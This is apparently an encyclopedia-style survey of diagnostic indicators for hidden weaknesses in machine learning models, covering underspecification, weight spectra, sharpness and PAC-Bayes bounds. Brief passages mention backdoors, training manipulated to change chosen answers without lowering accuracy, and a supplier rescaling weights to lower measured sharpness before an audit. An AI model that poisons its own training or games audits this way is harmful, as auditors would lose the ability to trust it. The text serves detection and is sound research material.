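# Diagnostic indicators of hidden weaknesses in machine learning models

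## What accuracy reports and what a diagnostic indicator adds

A diagnostic indicator is a single number, other than accuracy, computed for a whole machine learning model to predict a failure that its accuracy does not show. Some indicators come from the model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Others come from the way the model represents its inputs internally, or from its answers. Researchers have proposed many indicators, which they variously call complexity measures, generalization metrics or markers. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories.

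All diagnostic indicators compete with accuracy. Developers measure accuracy by setting aside some labelled examples before training and then counting how many the trained model gets right. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) treats this split between training and test data as the field's basic trick, and also describes the usual complaints that a fixed test set invites gaming and that researchers fit their models to its quirks over time.

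The guarantee that a test set provides is nevertheless exact. Suppose the test examples are independent draws from the distribution P that also produced the training data. The test result then estimates the model's expected loss,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where f is the model, X an input from P, Y its correct label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, R(f) is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. The contract therefore covers an average over cases, and only cases of the same kind.

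Even so, measured accuracy is an estimate. A model that answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (the score on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (the expected score on the wider population of similar questions). It notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The estimate is also unreliable if test questions have leaked into the training data. For that reason, a NIST programme launched in July 2026 does not give developers access to its test sets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

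### Two classifiers with fifty errors each

Suppose two classifiers each read the same 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 from a portable scanner and 950 from a fixed one. Each misreads 50 images, so both have an accuracy of 95%. Classifier A makes errors at about the same rate on both scanners, misreading two or three of the portable images and 47 or 48 of the rest. Classifier B misreads 40 of the portable images and only 10 of the rest, so its accuracy on portable images is 20%.

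At a hospital where half the images come from portable scanners, A would still score 95%, but B would drop to just under 60%, the average of 20% and 98.9%. In a clinic without portable scanners, B would be the better choice, at 98.9% against 95%. The shared score of 95% would not help a buyer tell these cases apart, because overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies in the groups, weighted by each group's share of the test set. If a group makes up 5% of the test set, a model can get almost all of it wrong and lose at most five points of overall accuracy.

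Real scores have the same property. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on six tasks with strings of characters, such as counting the characters in a word. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, averaged 81.8%. On one task, finding the text between two given positions in a document of several hundred words, it gave the exact answer only 6.75% of the time, so it must have averaged about 97% on the other five. An average can also mix different kinds of unreliability. In an example from NIST's report, a set of language models scored roughly 83% on both word problems about small tables and questions about whether formal arguments are valid. On the table problems, results varied more between questions and less between repeated attempts at the same question than they did on the arguments. Asking again was therefore more likely to change the outcome on the arguments.

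A hidden weakness is a failure, like Classifier B's, that a model's accuracy on its standard test set does not show. Some hidden weaknesses affect a subgroup, but a model may also fail when the lighting changes, when an attacker alters the input, or after someone compresses it to run on a phone. D'Amour and colleagues argue that ordinary training can produce many models with equal accuracy but different hidden weaknesses, a condition they call underspecification.

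### Direct evaluations and indicators

The obvious way to find classifier B's weakness is to count its errors on portable images. This is a direct evaluation, which measures the behaviour of concern itself, on the inputs or under the conditions where it matters. A stress test is a direct evaluation on inputs designed or chosen to expose a particular kind of failure. D'Amour and colleagues describe several forms. In a stratified evaluation, the tester splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as skin type or scanner type, and compares the scores. In a shifted evaluation, the tester builds a new test set that differs from the training data in a specified way, for instance by adding noise to the images. In a contrastive evaluation, the tester modifies a single input and checks whether the answer changes when it should not.

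A breakdown of accuracy by subgroup is therefore a direct evaluation, even though it reveals what overall accuracy conceals. But authors use "diagnostic" for both kinds of work. Larni and colleagues call SyntaxBench a diagnostic benchmark, and it consists of tasks with right and wrong answers. *TIDE* (2026), short for tree-induced diagnostic evaluation, describes a procedure that uses one half of a dataset to identify a model's weaknesses and the other half to measure accuracy on the items linked to each weakness. Both are useful, but they measure the failure itself rather than predict it from something else.

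Direct evaluation requires people to think of the failure in advance and collect labelled examples of it. If the hospital had never recorded which scanner took each image, nobody could have split the X-rays by scanner. If only five of the 1,000 images had been portable, the split would have yielded almost no information. An indicator is meant to work where these requirements are hard to meet, especially before anyone has data from the place where the model will be used. But a single number for the whole model cannot identify portable scanners as the problem, so at best it gives people a reason to investigate further.

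Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, draw on an approach from medicine. Doctors use blood pressure and cholesterol to anticipate disease before symptoms appear, and often did so well before anyone understood the biology. Cholesterol, for example, was linked to heart disease long before anyone had mapped the pathways by which the body handles fats. Chou and colleagues propose treating neural networks the same way, by first finding measurements that are associated with later failure and studying the mechanism afterwards. They define a marker as a function that takes a model's weights θ and a dataset D of familiar data and returns one number that indicates possible failure on unfamiliar data. Accuracy fits this definition, as they acknowledge, but they add that it often fails to distinguish between models, and the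 term diagnostic indicator excludes it.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but it also shows that an indicator has to be checked against recorded outcomes. Doctors can interpret a high blood pressure reading because they followed many patients and recorded who fell ill. Medicine has also used surrogate measures in place of the outcome and been misled by them. For neural networks, the equivalent of the patients is a population of models whose failures somebody has already measured directly, and an indicator that hasn't been checked against such a population is a conjecture.

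### What each indicator requires

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository has its weights but rarely its training data, and a customer who uses a model over the internet may see only its outputs. Sorting indicators by the access they require is therefore practical.

Some diagnostic indicators require only the model's weights. The best known are based on the weight spectrum. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, compute the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N for a layer whose weight matrix W has N rows, then plot their distribution. In well-trained networks, the frequency of large eigenvalues usually falls off as a power law, λ^(−α). Fitting the exponent α for each layer and averaging the results gives one number for the model. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) associates smaller exponents with better generalization,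 and claims that tools of this kind can identify problems that training and test accuracies cannot. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related exponent to compare language models in large public collections.

Sharpness requires the training data as well. Write L(w) for the model's loss on its training data when its weights are w. The sharpness within a radius ρ is

S = max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all changes ε of size at most ρ.

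Sharpness is how far the loss rises when the weights are nudged in the worst direction. The hypothesis is that a model whose loss barely rises will do better on fresh data. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) nudge the model several times in a row, each time with a small random batch of training examples, and measure how much the sharpness fluctuates. For outsiders without the data, they propose that the developer compute the value and supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the calculation is correct without revealing the data. They estimate that such a proof would take 89 minutes for VGG-11, a small image network by current standards.

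An indicator based on internal features uses the model's activations on familiar inputs, commonly from the layer just before the final decision. In an image classifier, each picture becomes a point in a high-dimensional space, and all the pictures of cats form a cloud. The participation ratio is a rough count of the directions in which that cloud spreads. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions has a ratio of 10, and one that is nearly a line has a ratio close to 1.

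Other indicators need only a model's outputs on unlabelled data. One is average confidence, the mean probability that a classifier assigns to its top answer. If average confidence is 0.97 on images from the old hospital and 0.80 on images from the new one, the drop is a reason to worry. However, a model can be confident and wrong. A related indicator is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Chou and colleagues computed both on familiar data alone, to use them as markers before any new data exist.

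The last group of indicators compares a model with a reference model, typically a compressed or further-trained version with its original. The simplest is the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers, and measuring it requires no labels. Suppose the original and the compressed copy each get 950 of 1,000 cases right, but compression has spoiled 30 right answers and corrected 30 wrong ones. Accuracy is unchanged even though at least 60 answers differ. Models with similar accuracy before compression can also differ more after it. Tan and colleagues trained two image networks with accuracies of 0.920 and 0.918, then stored their weights at four-bit precision. One network's accuracy fell to 0.914 and the other's to 0.893.

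### How researchers judge an indicator

Most studies measure the weakness directly in each of a population of models, then check whether the indicator ranks the models in the same order. Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's version, τ, which Jiang and colleagues use, is the number of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. If the indicator swaps two neighbours and gets everything else right, five pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0 means 50%, the level expected by chance.

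Spearman's coefficient correlates the ranks themselves and usually gives a larger value than Kendall's, 0.8 in the example of four models. The difference matters when comparing papers that use different coefficients. Tan and colleagues tested directional sharpness on 1,152 image classifiers, and the same setting reached 0.902 by Spearman's coefficient and 0.702 by Kendall's.

Some weaknesses are either present or absent, such as a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave on command. For these, the suitable measure is the AUC, the probability that the indicator scores a randomly chosen flawed model as riskier than a randomly chosen sound one. With ten of each there are 100 such pairs. If the indicator ranks the flawed model as riskier in 90 of them, the AUC is 0.9; guessing would give 0.5. An AUC requires a decent number of both flawed and sound models. Tan and colleagues matched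 a sound and a flawed network on accuracy for each of five flaws, so accuracy can't explain any difference between them, but their main comparison has only one pair per flaw, which can only give an AUC of 0 or 1.

An indicator with a good AUC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a cut-off on the indicator flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 9 models with a backdoor and 99 without one, so only one in twelve flagged models has a backdoor.

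The hardest requirement for an indicator is to add something to what the user already knows from the model's accuracy, size and training recipe. Accuracy can be hard to beat, and Chou and colleagues found it was their best predictor on noisy or distorted versions of familiar pictures. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem of size and recipe with an indicator that is just the number of layers in a network, with random guesses between networks of equal depth. Over all their models, it would reach a τ of 0.362, enough to put about 68% of pairs in the right order. They then calculate τ only within small groups of models that differ in a single training setting, and average over the seven settings they varied. The same indicator drops to 0.11, and nearly all of that comes from the groups that differ in depth.

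The organizers of a contest on predicting generalization designed the scoring to address this concern. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much an indicator reduces uncertainty about generalization when settings such as the learning rate and depth are already known. Scores range from 0 to 1, and an indicator that only restated the depth would score 0 once depth was among the known settings.

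Ignoring the recipe can even reverse a conclusion. Martin and Mahoney reanalyzed about 150 models from that contest and found that, in one of its two tasks, better models had smaller exponents α within every group of equal depth but larger ones when all depths were pooled. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. A user who followed the pooled trend would choose badly among networks of any given depth.

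In a more recent paper, *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether statistics computed from a model's weights alone could predict how much accuracy it loses on unfamiliar data. They used 116 pretrained models for text, images, proteins and other data. Across all the models together, the average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.245. When they grouped the models by architecture and pretraining method, giving 15 groups, and chose a statistic for each group, the correlation was 0.824. In the same groups, the correlation for the number of parameters, which any developer could report, was 0.686, and this simpler measure matched or beat the chosen statistic in six groups.

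That comparison favours the weight statistics, because Bae and colleagues could pick a different statistic for each group but had only one way of counting parameters. The best single statistic, used throughout, averaged 0.724, about 0.04 above model size. The groups are also small, from 5 to 16 models. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 16 of those give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 in size, positive or negative. Chance alone would therefore produce one this strong 2 times in 15, and more often for someone who tries several statistics. Bae and colleagues have better evidence from three further families of models, covering brain recordings, genomes and proteins. For these, they wrote down the statistic and the direction of the effect before measuring the losses, and the direction was right each time.

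## Experiments on models with equal accuracy and different behaviour

An indicator can help only if models with the same accuracy fail in different ways. One way to test this is to train the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights and usually the order in which it receives the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues ran this experiment on image, medical and language models. Accuracy on the standard test barely changed from seed to seed, but the results of many stress tests changed much more.

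They attribute this to underspecification of the training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model. An underspecified pipeline is like one equation in two unknowns, which has many solutions. One of their examples is an epidemic model whose two unknowns are the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.6 and D = 2.5. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but the epidemic would peak with about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 6% in the second. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, equally good fits predicted peaks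 that were orders of magnitude apart, and the fitting program's starting guess for D determined the prediction.

### Failures that a new seed would not remove

Some hidden weaknesses have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe one, which they call a structural failure, in a network for diagnosing skin cancer. The network relied heavily on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case a model needed the ink to get the best possible score. Retraining with a new seed would not remove the fault, because using the ink improves accuracy on such data. An indicator could rank models from this pipeline, but none would be sound, so the developer would need different data.

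When a pipeline is underspecified, there may be models without the fault that score just as well, but the developer has no reason to choose them based on accuracy. An indicator could be most useful in these cases. To look for them, D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of a model, confirmed that their standard scores were nearly equal, and ran stress tests on all of them. They then checked whether the stress-test scores varied widely, whether standard accuracy predicted those scores, and whether the variation reflected real differences between the copies or just chance from using a small test set.

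### Image classifiers

ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. D'Amour and colleagues used it to train 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, and to adapt 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. The ImageNet-C stress tests apply corruptions such as pixelation and blur to the ordinary test photographs. The ObjectNet stress test contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

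| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy between copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on the standard test. Accuracy within two standard deviations of the average ranged from roughly 15% to 25% on pixelated images and from 75.7% to 76.1% on the standard test. The test has 50,000 images, so sampling error in each score is only about 0.2 points and cannot explain the difference. A developer could not have used standard accuracy to pick the better copies, because for both networks the confidence intervals for the correlation between standard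 accuracy and accuracy on each corruption included zero. ObjectNet was a partial exception, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could be chance, and 0.47 for BiT, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

These spreads are small compared with the losses shared by all the copies. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated images, and the best of 50 copies would probably score about five points above the average copy. Switching to BiT would gain 36 points, and its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs was already a reason to choose it. So even an indicator that always identified the best seed would have recovered only a small part of the loss on pixelated images.

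Copies of ResNet-50 with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also often disagreed about individual pictures. On average, two copies gave different answers on 16% of those photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because models that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked whether the copies' accuracy varied more than it would if the errors had fallen at random among them. It did on ObjectNet, but on the ordinary photographs the small differences in accuracy were about what random errors would produce.

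### Medical models

In medical imaging, the differences were harder to separate from chance because the test sets were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 in the standard test, and a statistical comparison that allowed for the difference in sample size gave a p-value of 0.007. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the copies' calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual rate of disease. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had markedly different calibration on the new one.

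The evidence from a skin-condition classifier is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues again compared ten copies, and accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. Chance could easily explain this for three of the four skin types they tested. For type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, they estimated that chance would produce so much variation about 3% of the time. But four independent tests would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 11% of the time, and they call the analysis exploratory.

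A model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records gave clearer results. Its 15 copies used three types of recurrent unit with five seeds each, and scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the standard measure. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread out. In two copies that differed only in their seed, these changes reversed many more decisions in one than in the other, and most of the reversals were for different patients or at different times. The reliance on timing was avoidable, since a model trained without the timestamps did equally well on the standard test.

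Underspecification also occurs in models simpler than deep networks. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People inherit some variants together, so researchers often group those variants and use one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the groups. The scores were about equally accurate on British participants in a large health database, but their accuracy varied far more on the other participants. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two sets of participants was only 0.135.

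### Language models

For language, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a model that learns from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", across many professions. D'Amour and colleagues then correlated each model's preferences with the actual percentage of women in those jobs. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero. The 100 models had nearly equal standard scores, between 0.87 and 0.90, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy was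 between 96.0% and 96.5% and the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found almost as wide a range, 0.31 to 0.55, by comparing different types of model. On both tasks, a model's standard score was a poor guide to its reliance on gender.

A third task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main standard test. The rank correlation between this score and stress-test accuracy was below 0.2 for nine of the 12 stress tests. It was 0.33 for one test that added irrelevant text and about 0.4 for the two with spelling mistakes. Standard accuracy was therefore a weak indicator of some weaknesses and close to useless for detecting most of them.

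The stress tests also ranked the models differently. Models that coped well with negation did not necessarily cope well with antonyms. This limits any diagnostic indicator, because a single number can put the models in only one order. If four stress tests ranked a set of models in uncorrelated orders, no indicator could have a rank correlation above 0.5 with all four. D'Amour and colleagues derive a similar result for a simple network whose first layer is random. Two random draws of that layer give models with the same error on familiar data. For either model, there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and leaves the other's almost unchanged, so which model is safer depends on the shift.

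The choice of random seed can also affect published comparisons. On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in language models, the overall scores of the five BERT versions pretrained with different seeds spanned 3.35 points. This was wider than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. A stress-test score therefore describes one set of weights, and a claim about an architecture needs results from several seeds.

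### Searching for different models on purpose

Changing the random seed produces only some of the models that a training pipeline could return. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched for more by training several models together and penalizing them for relying on the same features. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients, and it is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. A model's input gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. In one example, three models that answered questions about photographs gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but used different parts of the image.

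Teney and colleagues also propose a formal measure, the degree of underspecification. It is the volume of a set of acceptable models, H′, divided by the volume of all the models that an architecture can represent, H:

degree = vol(H′) / vol(H).

H′ is the largest set of models in which every model has low error on the training and validation data, and any two models almost always give different answers on out-of-distribution data. The last condition is too strict if taken literally, because Teney and colleagues define the measure for questions with two possible answers, so at least two of any three models must agree on each input. In practice, they count how many sufficiently different models they can train.

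They conclude that, without further assumptions, the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data is not guaranteed to be the best on unfamiliar data. Accuracy can still be a useful guide, as it was between ResNet-50 and BiT. Other indicators computed from familiar data have the same limitation, so using them requires either an assumption about which features will stay reliable or evidence that the indicator has worked on similar shifts before. The method of Teney and colleagues produced some models that did better on unfamiliar data, but choosing them also required further information, either labelled examples of that data or expert knowledge of the task.

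### Two comparisons from 2026

The differences between seeds are accidental, but people can also create hidden failures deliberately. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking whether an outside company trained a model as instructed. To show why accuracy is a poor check, the paper compares normal training with training that an attacker manipulated to change the answers on ten chosen examples. In a ResNet, an image network, all ten answers changed, but accuracy was 93.06%, compared with 93.14% after normal training. All ten manipulations also succeeded in Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and its accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) was 0.024 points higher than after normal training. Such small differences are expected, since ten changed answers in a test of 10,000 can move accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

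*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) compares two replicas of a network that recognizes spoken commands and whose units exchange brief pulses called spikes. The replicas were trained with different seeds and had accuracies of 72.28% and 72.53%. Dikmen took 100 recordings and tried every way of moving one recorded spike into a neighbouring 10-millisecond time step, which produced about 1.3 million altered inputs for each replica. The predicted command changed for 3,564 of them in replica A and 18,566 in replica B, a 5.2-fold difference.

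Four recordings account for all of replica B's excess in this count. They produced 15,760 changes in B and 369 in A, while on the other 96 recordings B had slightly fewer changes than A. B recognized the command correctly however the pulse moved in 70 recordings, compared with 67 for A, so it is the better model if that is the aim. An indicator checked against these two replicas could therefore look right or wrong depending on which count the researcher used. The fivefold difference also comes from only two seeds and 100 recordings, so it is a poor guide to how much such networks usually differ.

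Another of Dikmen's experiments shows that a model's behaviour can change when its weights do not. Dikmen tested a more accurate spiking classifier on recordings in batches of 256, then repeated the test with the order reversed within each batch. The predicted command changed for 531 of 9,981 recordings, but accuracy fell only from 86.33% to 85.86%. The predictions changed because a flaw in the public code let recordings in the same batch affect one another. An indicator computed only from the weights would have had the same value in both runs.

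### Networks with the same output but different organization

Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still respond differently to changes in their weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms for the same idea, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind it. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate. Kumar and colleagues compare the two to tangled and well-organized code.

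Kumar and colleagues used very small networks that each draw a single image. The network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a screen of 15. The program then made random changes to the chosen networks to produce the next generation. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered form, then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, and its output was effectively identical to the original picture.

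Because the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, Kumar and colleagues could also draw the activity of every internal neuron as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. They then varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the bred network opened the mouth or closed one eye and left the rest of the face recognizable. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry.

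The copy may contain the same features in combinations of neurons, where someone looking at individual neurons would miss them. Kumar and colleagues tested this by moving the weights in random directions and examining combinations of neurons, and the copy still looked disorganized. They chose which examples to print, but published the full set.

No test of the finished pictures could reveal this difference, because every pixel matches. It would matter only if someone trained the networks further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested that case. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, which a network can compute as

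y = k · (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k = 1.

The single weight k sets the slope on both the positive and negative sides of x. Suppose someone trains this network only on positive values of x, first towards a slope of 1.2 and then back to 1. If training adjusts k, the negative side changes too, then returns to its original shape. In a network that represents the two sides separately but not independently, training on the positive side can distort the negative side, and the training data has no negative values of x to correct the distortion.

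Lehman and Stanley repeated this cycle many times and measured the error on the untrained side. They compared hand-built unified networks with networks trained from scratch, and ran a similar experiment on Picbreeder images. In both cases the unified networks forgot substantially less. Forgetting also fell when they trained new networks to copy the internal representations of unified ones, which suggests that the organization matters, not just the network's origin. However, the advantage holds for changes that fit the existing organization. An asymmetric change can break a network built around symmetry, and so can a symmetric change that is too large. A developer who doesn't know what later training will involve therefore cannot assume that a unified network will forget less.

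The main objection is that results from picture-drawing networks may not apply to large models. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a "toy domain" and the comparison with language models an analogy. A skull network learns one picture from examples that cover every pixel, whereas a language model has to handle sentences it has never seen, which may favour reusing the same mechanism. As evidence from a larger model, they report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. This is consistent with separate counting mechanisms, but a single mechanism sensitive to wording could make the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues also accept that such signs may disappear in larger models while the fracture remains, which would make the hypothesis difficult to test from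 behaviour alone.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not yet provide a diagnostic indicator. Kumar and colleagues judged the skull networks largely by eye, using pictures of each neuron's response to every possible input, and nobody can make such pictures for a language model. A simple measure of internal change may not be enough. When Dikmen moved single pulses in the more accurate spiking classifier, the size of the change in its final block of layers had almost no relation to the size of the change in the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival. The typical rank correlation was 0.05 among inputs that changed the block at all. An indicator of fracture would also need ordinary networks that differ in how fractured they are, but the conventionally trained copies that Kumar and colleagues describe were all fractured.

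## Theoretical reasons for reading risk from weights and loss surfaces

Networks with equal accuracy can differ internally in many ways, and most of these differences may be harmless. A theory could explain why a particular measurement should matter before anyone has tested it on many models. Researchers have developed theoretical arguments for sharpness, the weight spectrum and a newer measure called the local learning coefficient. These arguments all concern the generalization gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data of the same kind.

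### Sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds

Sharpness, the rise in training loss after a small change in the weights, depends on the curvature of the loss, because the slope at a minimum is zero. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L, and for a small change ε in the weights w,

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ½ εᵀHε.

The worst weight change of size at most ρ raises the loss by ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. Random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the trace of H, the sum of its eigenvalues. Researchers use both the largest eigenvalue and the trace as measures of sharpness.

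The usual argument that flat minima generalize better relies on PAC-Bayes bounds. These apply to a randomized model, which draws its weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. The analyst fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data. With high probability, the model's average loss on fresh data is then at most its average loss on the training data plus a penalty (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*). The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P.

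Suppose P is normal noise with standard deviation σ around the initial weights, and Q is the same noise around the trained weights. If the two centres are a distance D apart, the KL divergence is D²/(2σ²). For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, a common form of the bound has a penalty of about √(KL/(2n)). With n = 50,000, D = 20 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 20,000 and the penalty is 0.45. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the penalty to 0.22, but more noise also raises the training loss by an amount that depends on the trace of H. At a flat minimum, the same noise raises the training loss less, so σ can be larger and the bound smaller.

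A bound is an upper limit on error, so a high bound is not evidence that a model will fail. Rouchouse and colleagues computed bounds for image networks with test accuracy of at least 86%, and some of the bounds were vacuous, meaning they were above 100% error. The bound also applies to the noisy model, whereas developers normally deploy the single network at its centre.

### The rescaling objection

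Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the more basic problem that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing any of its outputs. Their argument uses the ReLU, a common unit that computes max(z, 0). Multiplying z by a positive number multiplies the unit's output by the same number. So in a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying all the first-layer weights and biases by 10 and dividing the second-layer weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input.

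The smallest such network has one hidden unit and two weights:

f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0).

Suppose the training data consist of one example, x = 1 with the correct output 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit it perfectly. For a perfect fit under this loss, *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) gives the trace of the Hessian as the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. Here the two derivatives are w₂ and w₁, so the trace is w₁² + w₂². The trace is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second, so the second is about 50 times sharper even though both compute the same function.

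The difference comes from applying the same absolute change to weights of very different sizes. Adding 0.1 to w₂ in the first network moves the output from 1 to 1.1, for a loss of 0.005. In the second network, the same change doubles w₂, which moves the output to 2 and the loss to 0.5. Increasing the factor beyond 10 would increase the second network's sharpness without limit. The PAC-Bayes penalty has the same defect. In a similar example from Rouchouse and colleagues, the KL divergence grows with the square of the factor.

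Dinh and colleagues point out that defining flatness by the volume of the low-loss region makes every minimum equally flat. The region around (1, 1) includes a thin band around every rescaled copy (c, 1/c), and the total area of that band is infinite.

The objection shows that raw sharpness does not depend only on the function a network computes. Raw sharpness could still be informative among networks trained with the same recipe, because ordinary training does not choose among rescaled copies at random and may give these networks weights of similar size. Comparisons between recipes are less reliable, since a setting that changes the size of the weights can also change the sharpness. A supplier could also rescale a network before an audit to lower its measured sharpness.

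### Measures that allow for scale

The simplest correction is to change each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, this replaces the trace by w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁², which is 2 for both networks. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures the size of a weight change by its effect on the model's output probabilities, and claims that the resulting sharpness stays the same under every smooth change of weights that preserves the function. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all networks that differ only by rescaling or by the order of their hidden units as a single point, defines flatness on the space of these points, and proves that this flatness is linked to generalization.

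Rouchouse and colleagues apply a similar idea to the bound itself. They give an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the rescalings of both distributions that minimize the KL divergence between them. In their experiments, the divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

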